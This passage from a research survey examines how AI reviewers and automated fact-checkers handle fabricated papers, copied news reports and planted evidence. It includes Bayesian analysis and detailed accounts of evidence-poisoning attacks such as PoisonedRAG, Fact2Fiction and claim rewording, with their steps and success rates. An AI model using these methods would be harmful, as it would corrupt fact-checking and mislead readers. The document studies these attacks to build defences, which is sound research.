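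Jiang and colleagues tried two remedies on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. One added an explicit integrity check to the normal review, and the other dropped the review and asked only whether the paper contained fabricated or unsupported material. The table shows the share of fabricated papers each method caught and the share of real papers it wrongly flagged (the false-positive rate).

| Reviewer | Review with check: caught / wrongly flagged | Check only: caught / wrongly flagged |
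|---|---|---|
| o3 | 81.6% / 44.9% | 98.0% / 84.0% |
| o4-mini | 0% / 8.0% | 64.0% / 74.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 24.0% / 12.0% |

o3 with a full review gave the best result, but it would still be hard to use. If 2 per cent of submissions to a conference were fabricated, fewer than 4 per cent of the papers it flagged would be fabricated. Adding the check also raised the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold from 28 to 44 per cent. Some of the extra acceptances may have been real papers, because half the papers were real and the published rates combine real and fabricated ones.

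### Newer reviewers and what they can check

Some AI reviewers are now better at finding errors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Depending on the system and the field, the twelve systems they tested found between 1 and 81 per cent of the errors. The best systems found about 91 per cent of the numerical errors, including some that changed only the second decimal place.

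Results depended heavily on whether a system used its tools. Claude Code, a coding agent, could run calculations in every test. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, it never ran any and found 28.8 per cent of the astrophysics errors. Given detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and found 61.0 per cent, but it still never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical, which the researchers built, has to read the cited papers. It caught 46.7 per cent of false statements about sources in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where the models' knowledge of the literature is probably better.

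Older models with simpler instructions did much worse. Alharbi planted 145 errors, and two open-weight models found 12.1 per cent of them. A short instruction to verify the contents raised the share to 22.2 per cent.

False alarms were less of a problem for the newer systems. For most of them, fewer than 10 per cent of objections to unaltered papers were clearly wrong. (This is a share of objections, so it isn't comparable with the share of real papers that o3 wrongly flagged.) Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Of those raised by the stronger systems, 30 per cent were wrong in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning.

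A planted error is easier to find than a complete fabrication, because it conflicts with something else in a real paper or in its sources. Someone who invents an entire study can make the abstract, tables and statistics agree, so the reviewer needs information from outside the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* describes an audit by Luo and colleagues in which reviewers looked for hidden faults in the methods behind AI-written papers. Their accuracy was 53.7 per cent with only the manuscript and 81.5 per cent with records of how the AI system had done the work. A fabricator would have to forge those records too and make them consistent with the paper.

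References can also be checked against outside sources, but human reviewers concentrate on methods and results and rarely confirm that a cited paper exists. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-invented citations in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. These seem to come from careless use of writing tools rather than an intent to deceive. Software can easily check whether a cited paper exists, but establishing that it supports the statement attached to it is harder, as the scores for citation errors show.

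### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested what would happen if a fabrication looked academic but was not written to convince anyone who read it. In early 2024, she and her colleagues published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that no reviewer has checked) about bixonimania, an eye condition they had made up. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she invented a university and a lead author because she expected AI systems to give weight to both.

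The preprints were full of clues that they were fake. The author's name means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper states, "This entire paper is made up." Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some questions to the chatbots named the disease, and others only described symptoms. In Osmanovic Thunström's own conversations, the chatbot mentioned bixonimania only after ruling out more common explanations.

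This demonstration used chatbots from 2024 and had no control group. It doesn't show how often they made the mistake, or whether the blog posts alone would have misled them. Hardly anything else on the web mentioned bixonimania, so the academic format may have mattered less than the lack of competing pages. Getting an AI system to find an invented source is a separate problem from making the source convincing. People made the mistake too when a peer-reviewed journal article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave the invented disease a more respectable source than the preprints.

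## One source made to look like many

The journal article that cited a bixonimania preprint looked like a second source for the disease, but it had no new information. The Millbrook story has the same weakness, because the second, third and fourth sites add nothing to the first.

### What several reports are worth

Suppose a site is three times as likely to report a contamination if it happened as if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, one report multiplies the odds of contamination by 3, and three independent reports multiply them by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. If two of the sites copied the third, the three reports together multiply the odds by only 3, because the copies would have appeared whether or not the first report was true.

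A reader who gives a story a 10 per cent chance of being true starts with odds of 1 to 9. If each independent report triples the odds, three of them raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. Three copies of the same report count only once, so they raise the odds to 1 to 3, or 25 per cent.

Reports are independent, in the narrow sense used here, if reading one would not help someone predict another once they knew whether the event happened. Honest reports of a real event resemble each other because they describe the same thing, but they can still be independent in this sense.

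Readers often can't tell whether sites share a source. Let $p$ be the probability that a site reports a claim if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability if it is false. Let $c$ be the probability that all $n$ sites rely on a common source, in which case either all of them report the claim or none does. If all $n$ sites report it, the odds are multiplied by

$$\frac{c\,p + (1-c)\,p^n}{c\,q + (1-c)\,q^n}.$$

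With $p = 0.6$, $q = 0.2$, $c = 0.5$ and three reports, this is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.216}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.008} = \frac{0.408}{0.104} \approx 3.9.$$

The reader's belief rises from 10 to about 30 per cent, much closer to the result for copies than to the result for independent reports. Three independent sites would all report the same falsehood only 0.8 per cent of the time, while a common source would put it on all three 20 per cent of the time. Adding reports doesn't strengthen the evidence. Two reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 4, three by 3.9 and five by 3.4. The multiplier approaches 3 as the number of reports grows, because unanimity among many sites is a sign of a common source.

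Reports of a false claim may also be more likely to share a source, since a real event can have many witnesses and an invented one may have only one author. The formula then needs separate values of $c$ for true claims (in the numerator) and false claims (in the denominator). If $c$ is 0.3 for true claims and 0.9 for false ones, three reports multiply the odds by about 1.8, which makes them weaker evidence than one report. As the number of reports grows, the multiplier approaches $(0.3 \times 0.6)/(0.9 \times 0.2) = 1$, which means the reports provide no evidence.

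A system cannot in general tell from reports alone whether they share a source. Bara (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* with two matching reports, each 70 per cent reliable, about a claim that starts at even odds. The claim is 70 per cent likely to be true if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5 per cent likely if they are independent. A rule based only on the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

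Some reports are partly dependent. Several people who read the same laboratory report share its errors but make their own reading mistakes, so a second reader adds a little. In Bara's model, $m$ such reports are worth

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports. If $\rho$ is one third, no number of reports is worth more than three independent ones.

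Bara tested the model by having a small LLM estimate a fictional company's revenue from a memo. When a program combined 32 estimates from one memo as if they were independent, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure only 26 per cent of the time. Allowing for the shared memo kept this above 85 per cent. The LLM also tended to repeat its reading mistakes, with a correlation of 0.72, which by the formula makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent ones. The same problem affects agents that vote after reading the same feed, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

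### Truth discovery and copy detection

Truth-discovery algorithms take conflicting answers from many sources and estimate which answers are true and which sources are reliable, both at once. A source counts as reliable if its claims are probably true, and a claim counts as probably true if reliable sources make it. An early example is TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu described in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (2008). In its basic form, it alternates between two calculations until the numbers settle:

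$$s(f) = 1 - \prod_{w \in W(f)} \bigl(1 - t(w)\bigr), \qquad t(w) = \operatorname{mean}\{s(f) \mid f \in F(w)\}.$$

Here $s(f)$ is the confidence in claim $f$, $t(w)$ is the trust in site $w$, $W(f)$ is the set of sites that make the claim, and $F(w)$ is the set of claims the site makes. The product treats the sites as independent. Five sites with a trust of only 0.6 therefore give a claim a confidence of $1 - 0.4^5$, or 0.99. (The full algorithm scales such figures down, partly because sites copy each other.)

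A simple voting version shows how coordinated sources can exploit this loop. Suppose seven sites answer ten questions about Millbrook. Three honest sites get everything right. Four coordinated sites answer six questions correctly and give the same false answer to each of the other four. At first every vote counts equally, so the coordinated sites win those four questions. The algorithm then rates them 100 per cent reliable and the honest sites 60 per cent. If it weights votes by reliability, any two coordinated sites now have 2 votes and can outvote all three honest sites, which have 1.8 between them, on the next question. A coordinated minority can also earn a high rating by publishing accurate weather reports and sports results before it publishes a lie.

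Copy detection looks for shared mistakes. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) points out that accurate sources agree on true answers, but independent sources rarely make the same error. Suppose two sources are each right 80 per cent of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $0.2 \times 0.2/10 = 0.004$. If one source copies everything from the other, the probability is 0.2, which is 50 times higher. A shared correct answer is only 1.25 times more likely under copying (0.8 against 0.64), so one shared mistake is as strong a sign of copying as 17 or 18 shared correct answers.

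*Data Fusion* (2015) gives an example in which two of five sources copy a third, so the third source's mistakes can win three votes to two. The method it describes estimates the probability of copying between each pair of sources and takes it into account when deciding which answers are true. It estimates truth, accuracy and copying in turn. If it identified the four coordinated Millbrook sites as copies, they would count as about one vote together, and the honest sites would win.

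Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are mistakes. In the Millbrook example, the first vote marked the false answers as true. An algorithm that used that result to look for copying would find nothing suspicious about the coordinated sites, but would find that the honest sites shared four "mistakes". Copy detection also needs sources with many answers in common, and four new sites with one story have only a few.

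*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that shared mistakes reveal only some of the relations between sources. It also covers methods that estimate more general correlations or use outside information, such as who follows and retweets whom on Twitter.

### Repetition and source preferences in LLMs

An LLM has no explicit rule for weighing sources, so researchers infer how it weighs them from its answers. *Whose Facts Win?* gave 13 open-weight models two tables that differed in one detail about an invented person, place or product, and measured how naming the sources changed the answers. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

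Repetition reversed this order. When two social media accounts contradicted a government agency, all 13 models favoured the accounts. Showing one account's table twice shifted the answers by an average of 30 points, almost as much as the 34-point average shift from showing tables from two accounts. Putting both accounts' names above a single table shifted the answers by only 6 points. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of sources.

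Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of source preferences. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answers with a repeated table as without it. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the original source preferences. The test used the same kind of tables as the training, so it doesn't show that the method works on ordinary articles.

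A claim can also sway a model when it has no named source. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small open-weight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer and asked again. With no speaker named, the models abandoned 66.5 per cent of their correct answers. Attributing the lines to a panel of experts raised this to 79.4 per cent. When simply asked to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3 per cent.

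The effect didn't require repetition. In a smaller test on two of the models, a single unattributed line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, compared with 74.7 per cent for six identical lines and 62.7 per cent for six named speakers. These models have at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may change fewer of their correct answers.

### Recognising a shared source and allowing for it

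The strongest current models can weigh dependent reports correctly if they are told how dependent the reports are. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this with 2,976 puzzles. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source issued three reports that were each 65 per cent reliable. The prompt gave the correlation between reports from the same source. Three matching reports from one source count as three independent reports if the correlation is 0, as 1.7 if it is 0.3, and as one if it is 1.

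Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three perfectly correlated reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna mostly stayed close to the starting probability, regardless of the reports.

One remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this discards evidence when the reports from a source are independent. In that case, the instruction raised the mean squared error of Opus and Sol from almost zero to 0.044. It also increased Haiku's error, but reduced it when the reports were perfectly correlated.

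Real reports don't state how correlated they are. When Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles, although nobody could expect a perfect score without the numbers. An attacker can also lie about where a report came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when the origin is unverified.

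Models may also recognise a shared source and then fail to allow for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, where one clinical trial can produce several publications. In one case, the model saw the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, a later analysis of the same trial, and a report of a separate trial. It correctly identified the separate trial in all ten attempts. When a different prompt asked it to combine the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

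The same thing happened with two other treatments. In two further cases, labelling each paper with its trial and telling the model to group papers by trial reduced the error from four out of five attempts to none, and the model still gave separate trials appropriate weight. The repeated attempts used identical inputs, so the evidence comes from only five medical topics.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found that how much models respond to shared sourcing depends heavily on the model and the set-up. In one test, changing whether two reports came from the same original record or from separate ones shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. In a second test, which also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, the shifts were 70 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Sol. Track records had far more effect on Sol, which always switched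 sides when two conflicting sources exchanged them. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5 per cent of the time, but exchanging the records had no effect on its choices.

### Copies in the news

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common copying is in ordinary news. They took 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019 and broke each into overlapping sequences of five words. For two articles with sets of sequences $A$ and $B$, the similarity is

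$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is 0 if they share no sequence and 1 if they share them all. Software linked articles from different outlets with an estimated similarity of about 0.6 or more, and joined the linked articles into groups.

In the sample, 18.9 per cent of articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 per cent of the full collection and many articles' near-copies were missing from it. In a labelled sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices. Removing this text eliminated most false matches and left the share at 18.9 per cent.

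Most of this copying is legitimate, so a system can't treat it as a sign of deception. But it means dozens of outlets can run an honest story that came from only one reporter.

### How LLM judges respond to copies

Metales and colleagues next showed four LLM judges 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The reports came from invented outlets, and the copies were identical. The table gives the share of false claims each judge accepted.

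| Judge | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words | 3 copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because they had no other information about these people. As with MISBELIEF, accepting a false report was not always a mistake, but two extra copies should not have raised phi4's acceptance from 21 to 90 per cent. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", its acceptance still rose from 33 to 96 per cent.

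Acceptance depended on the number of outlets as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 per cent. Well-known names didn't increase acceptance, and phi4 and Gemini Pro were less likely to accept identical text when it was attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News than when it was attributed to invented outlets.

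Llama and phi4 ignored the note about the shared source, and Flash partly followed it. The note lowered Gemini Pro's acceptance too far, since three copies from one source should count about as much as one report, and it accepted single reports 64 per cent of the time. Gemini Pro also rejected every true claim that carried the note, so anyone able to attach a false note could suppress an accurate story. A false note saying that copies were independent didn't significantly raise any judge's acceptance. A table listing each report's outlet and original source worked better than the note for Llama and Flash, lowering their acceptance to 42 and 49 per cent.

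These judges are small or date from 2025, and the best newer models may do better, as the results from Shao and colleagues suggest.

### Removing copies before the judge sees them

If a judge can't discount copies, a system can remove them first. Metales and colleagues simulated a model that keeps learning from news and uses an LLM judge to approve each claim. Every copied lie had one original report and ten copies. Half of the true claims had one independent origin, and the rest had two or three.

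Showing the judge only the earliest report from each group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least because it already accepted most single reports.

Counting reports without a judge worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with three reports let in every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate groups of copies let in 57 per cent of the copied lies, because a single unrecognised copy looks like a second source. The software recognised a lightly edited copy 92 per cent of the time, so the chance of missing at least one of ten was $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57 per cent. The two-group rule also blocked true claims with only one origin.

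### Why rewriting defeats text matching

Matching five-word sequences identifies reprints well, even after an editor removes the credit and cuts the ending, but it fails when an LLM rewrites the article. "The operator altered the chlorine logs for nine days" and "For nine days, staff at the plant changed records of chlorine levels" describe the same allegation but share no five-word sequence. Three LLMs each rewrote 200 articles, keeping the facts and names, and the software linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

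Metales and colleagues therefore looked for new information. A reporter who investigates separately usually finds another witness, place or figure, while a rewrite mostly repeats the original's details. For an earlier report $o$ and a later one $r$, their novelty score is

$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|},$$

where $E$ is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report. The score is the share of these items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one, and the test labels anything below 0.4 a copy. If a second Millbrook article contains ten such items and nine of them appear in the first, its score is 0.1.

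The novelty test caught 81 to 91 per cent of the rewrites, depending on which LLM wrote them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. An established method that compares the words two articles use, giving more weight to rare ones, separated rewrites from independent reports about equally well. When phi4 added a few invented names and quotations to each rewrite, the novelty test caught 74 per cent. It caught only 17 per cent of real articles that came from the same source as an earlier one, because journalists who rewrite agency copy or a press release usually add details.

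The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both tests on the altered articles. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Judge and evidence | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Reworded lies with invented details | Lies from colluding outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 67% | 62% |
| phi4, one report per group | 49% | 9% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
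| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34% | 56% | 62% | 62% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, one report per group | 24% | 7% | 9% | 25% | 30% |

Far fewer reworded lies got through with the defence. The result for copied lies is partly circular, because the same text-matching software had found the groups of reprints used in the test. The judges also saw only the outlet and the inserted sentence, so the experiment doesn't measure how they would respond to complete articles.

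Llama's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 10 points, or nearly a third, because repetition had led it to accept those claims too. Phi4's rate fell by only 2 points, but it had already rejected about half of the true claims. The benefit depends on how often true stories have several independent reports. In a town with one newspaper, an accurate report and a fabrication would each reach the judge as a single report.

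### Outlets that collude without copying

Removing copies had almost no effect on colluding outlets, which agree on a false claim but write separate stories about it, so there was no copying for the tests to find. The model phi4 accepted 61 per cent of these false claims with the defence and 62 per cent without it. The rule that requires two separate groups accepted 99 per cent of them.

Treating reports as copies on weaker evidence would not solve this, because honest reports of the same event also share names and figures. In the simulation, when independent groups were mistakenly merged 30 per cent of the time, phi4 accepted fewer colluding lies (48 per cent, down from 58) but also fewer true claims (42 per cent, down from 49).

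Metales and colleagues suggest checking ownership records, agency credits, publication times and shared errors as well as an article's wording. Investigators use similar evidence to identify real networks of linked sites. An ownership record might show who is behind the four Millbrook sites, but it would not connect four separate owners who had privately agreed on the story.

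## Planting false evidence where fact-checking systems search

The four Millbrook sites can mislead a fact-checker only if its search finds them. Researchers use the term evidence poisoning for placing false or altered documents where a system will retrieve them. Such an attack has to meet two conditions: the system must retrieve the planted document, and the document must then change the verdict. The chance of success is

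$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{verdict changes} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

To succeed, a planted document must be retrieved and then change the system's verdict. If a search returns the document 80 per cent of the time, and it changes the verdict in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A convincing forgery has no effect if it ranks two-hundredth and the system uses only the top five results. A page that only repeats the claim is easy to retrieve but unlikely to change the verdict. Invented statistics and expert quotations mainly help a document change the verdict once it has been retrieved.

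Both conditions are easier to meet on a subject like Millbrook's chlorine, which few other documents cover, than on a presidential debate, where planted documents would compete with thousands of honest ones.

### Adding and altering documents

*Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems* (Du, Bosselut and Manning, 2022) reports some of the first experiments on planting false evidence. Most of them used FEVER, a benchmark of claims to check against Wikipedia. For each claim that the original evidence refuted or left unsettled, the researchers had a language model called Grover write ten fake articles, then added them to the collection that the fact-checking system searched.

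Accuracy fell from 73.1 to 28.6 per cent for the CorefBERT system, from 70.8 to 29.0 per cent for KGAT and from 75.9 to 51.9 per cent for MLA. Most of the drop came from the first fake sentence. When each system could retrieve only one, accuracy still fell to 34.8, 34.1 and 60.9 per cent respectively.

Real news articles did much less harm. When the researchers repeated the test with 74 million real articles that shared keywords with the claims, accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points for the two systems they tried. The search found a news article for 99 per cent of claims, but the next step, which picks out relevant sentences, chose sentences from the fake articles far more often than from the real ones. Grover had written the fake articles for those specific claims, so they met the first condition much better than the larger set of loosely related real articles.

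Claims that the genuine evidence neither supported nor refuted were the most vulnerable. CorefBERT's accuracy on them fell from 72.1 to 17.5 per cent, while its accuracy on claims that Wikipedia refuted fell from 74.0 to 39.6 per cent. Du and colleagues connect this to data voids, which are topics with little reliable material.

In a second attack, the researchers added paraphrases of the claim to relevant Wikipedia articles, leaving the collection's size unchanged. This lowered accuracy nearly as much as the fake articles had, to 32.6 per cent for CorefBERT, 37.2 for KGAT and 52.7 for MLA.

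These attackers had some unrealistic advantages. Grover generated its fake text from the exact wording of each claim and copied about a fifth of the claims word for word. The FEVER test also assumed that the search would find a fake article if its title named the right person or thing. The systems were much smaller than today's LLMs, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Hiding true evidence

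Besides planting misleading evidence, an attacker can try to hide the evidence a system needs. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) calls the first attack planting and the second camouflaging. A system that can't find the relevant evidence tends to answer "not enough evidence", while planted evidence can make it accept a false claim.

Camouflaging doesn't require any false statements. One version paraphrases a sentence to leave out the detail that matters. This cut KGAT's accuracy on true claims from 89.0 to 51.0 per cent, and about 84 per cent of the changed verdicts became "not enough evidence". Another version alters the underlying characters in ways human readers can't see, and accuracy on true claims fell below 40 per cent.

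To plant evidence, the researchers rewrote sentences that refuted a false claim so that they supported it, then added the new versions to the collection. KGAT's accuracy on false claims fell from 71.2 to 38.4 per cent, even though the original sentences were still there. Adding a single sentence reduced it to about 44 per cent. When the evidence conflicted, the model often labelled the claim as supported. Planting evidence against true claims rarely worked.

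Camouflaging worked only when the attacker could replace the original text. To hide the evidence about Millbrook, the attacker would have to edit the utility's maintenance notice. Planting is the more realistic threat on the web because anyone can publish a new page.

### How splitting a claim protects a fact-checker

Later fact-checking systems split a claim into smaller questions, search for evidence on each and combine the answers. *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with a false claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, writes fake documents about the claim as a whole, such as a report that Connery's friends confirm the letter is real.

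A fact-checker that splits the claim might search for who first published the letter. Genuine pages trace it to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. The fake report doesn't cover the letter's origin, so the search is unlikely to return it, and it would do little to help the attacker even if it appeared. The satirical origin then gives the fact-checker a strong reason to reject the claim, whatever the friends supposedly said.

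Splitting a claim into parts before searching gives real but partial protection against planted evidence. In tests by He and colleagues, who added fake documents equal to 8 per cent of the honest ones, the PoisonedRAG attack reversed 57.4 per cent of the verdicts of a simple system that searches for the whole claim. It reversed 42.4 per cent for DEFAME, the fact-checker that SkillCheck extends, and 45.3 per cent for InFact, both of which split the claim.

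### How Fact2Fiction gets around it

He and colleagues' attack, Fact2Fiction, also splits the claim. One LLM predicts the smaller questions a fact-checker is likely to ask and chooses a false answer to each. A second LLM then writes short documents that support those answers.

Deciding all the false answers first keeps them consistent with each other, as true answers would be. A fact-checker examining the Millbrook story might check when the chlorine fell, who measured it and when people became ill. If someone invented the evidence for each question separately, one document might date the low readings to early March and another to the end of the month, after the illnesses. A fact-checker that compared the answers could detect the conflict.

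The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC. For each system, the researchers kept only the claims it had correctly labelled supported or refuted before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME and 274 for InFact. Each claim had its own collection of documents, 823 on average. An attack succeeded if it changed the verdict from refuted to supported or vice versa.

| Planted documents, as a share of honest ones | DEFAME: PoisonedRAG | DEFAME: Fact2Fiction | InFact: PoisonedRAG | InFact: Fact2Fiction |
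|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| 2% | 40.9% | 52.0% | 43.1% | 54.5% |
| 4% | 45.0% | 58.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| 8% | 42.4% | 63.6% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

Fact2Fiction's advantage ranged from 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points. It also removed most of the benefit of splitting the claim. At the 8 per cent level, it reversed 65.7 per cent of the simple system's verdicts, not much more than the share it reversed for DEFAME or InFact.

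An attack's success depends on how persuasive its planted documents are as well as how often they are retrieved. At the 1 per cent level, an attacker plants about eight documents per claim, and these made up roughly 65 per cent of what DEFAME retrieved under both attacks. Fact2Fiction reversed more verdicts than the other attack, so its documents must have been more persuasive. A cruder attack that planted only a statement of the desired conclusion supplied half of what DEFAME retrieved but reversed just 17.8 per cent of verdicts. Against InFact, Fact2Fiction supplied only a quarter of the retrieved evidence and still reversed 46.0 per cent.

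Some of these reversals may have nothing to do with the attack. An LLM can answer the same question differently on a second run, and the test included only claims that the systems had got right the first time.

The set-up also made the planted evidence easier to retrieve than it would be on the web. The systems searched a fixed collection and ranked documents by how closely their meaning matched the query. A new website would have to get into a search engine's index and then outrank established sites. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for both the attack and the fact-checkers. The attack also worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but newer models may be harder to mislead.

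### What a published justification reveals

Fact2Fiction begins by submitting the claim to the fact-checker and reading its justification. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a fact-checker rejects the claim that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, because the bill doesn't restrict growing food for personal use. The attacker then knows which point to contradict, and can invent evidence of registration rules that make home gardening impractical. The justification also shows which of the smaller questions mattered most, so the attacker can concentrate the fake documents on those questions.

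He and colleagues tested these two uses separately. At the 1 per cent level, spreading the documents evenly over the questions reduced success from 42.4 to 34.6 per cent on DEFAME and from 46.0 to 33.6 per cent on InFact. Those rates are about the same as PoisonedRAG's, so knowing where to concentrate the documents accounts for nearly all of Fact2Fiction's advantage when documents are scarce. At the 8 per cent level, concentrating them added only 3 or 4 points. Tailoring the false answers to the justification added 1.5 to 6.6 points, depending on the system and the number of documents.

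The researchers describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Their figures don't show how much a fact-checker would gain by keeping its reasons secret, because each comparison removed only one of the two uses of the justification. Spreading documents evenly is also a weak substitute for an attack made without seeing the justification, since the attacker could still guess that a claim about a gardening ban depends more on the text of the bill than on public reaction to it.

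Secrecy would also be hard to maintain. The code for DEFAME and InFact is public, so an attacker could run a copy and read its justifications in private. Honest users, however, would lose their best chance of noticing an attack. A journalist who sees that the Millbrook verdict is based on four unfamiliar websites has a reason to doubt it that the word "supported" alone would not provide. On this evidence, hiding justifications would hurt readers a lot and do little to stop an attacker who can plant many documents.

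### The defences He and colleagues tested

The researchers tested two defences at the 1 per cent level and considered a third. The first defence gave the fact-checker a paraphrase of the attacker's target claim instead of the original wording. The attack's success rate fell only slightly, to 39.4 per cent on both systems.

Fake documents written for the same purpose often resemble each other, so the second defence divides the retrieved documents into two groups by meaning and removes a group whose members are unusually alike. This reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate to 26.0 per cent on DEFAME and 26.6 per cent on InFact. It worked better against PoisonedRAG, whose success rate fell to 10.0 and 13.9 per cent, probably because Fact2Fiction's documents answer different questions and so have less in common.

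He and colleagues call current defences ineffective. That seems too harsh for the filter, which prevented about two fifths of the reversals. But the comparison covers only claims under attack, so it doesn't show how often the filter would discard honest reports that are similar because they describe the same event. Even with the filter, the two systems gave some kind of wrong verdict on about 47 per cent of the claims.

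The third defence flags unnatural text using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. The planted documents had about the same perplexity as the genuine ones, so no cutoff would separate them well.

### Changing only the wording of the claim

An attacker who can't plant documents may still control the claim's wording. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether rewording alone can mislead fact-checkers that search the web. Its system has an LLM rewrite a claim, submits it to a stand-in fact-checker, and revises it until the verdict is wrong or the attempts run out. A separate check rejects versions that change the meaning too much.

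The rewrites interfere with different stages of fact-checking. Unusual synonyms can lead the search to worse evidence, and complicated grammar or irrelevant facts can disrupt the reasoning. Indirect references add a step, because a system checking a claim about "the facility that serves the county's second-largest town" must first identify it as the Millbrook plant.

The researchers tested three other fact-checkers on the 1,642 finished claims, about half of which were true. Accuracy fell from 78.7 to 53.7 per cent for DEFAME, from 77.5 to 61.9 per cent for HiSS and from 66.1 to 51.1 per cent for LEMMA. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. By the researchers' stricter count, which excludes rewrites that changed the meaning, the attack succeeded on 18.8 to 31.4 per cent of claims. Simpler tricks such as misspellings and lookalike characters succeeded on 4.3 to 12.1 per cent.

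Rewording a claim this much without changing its meaning is hard. The rewrites changed 42.1 per cent of verdicts on the stand-in system, but the success rate fell to 36.6 per cent once the researchers removed invalid rewrites. The final check was also looser than the one used during rewriting, although people reviewed the doubtful cases. One technique adds speculative wording, which can weaken a claim. "The operator may have altered the logs" is weaker than "the operator altered the logs" and could deserve a different verdict. In some recorded successes, the system may therefore have reasonably given a different verdict because the claim had changed slightly.

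Ou and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training models on pairs of original and rewritten claims or checking the search queries and evidence before the system reaches a verdict.

### Which attacker is more realistic

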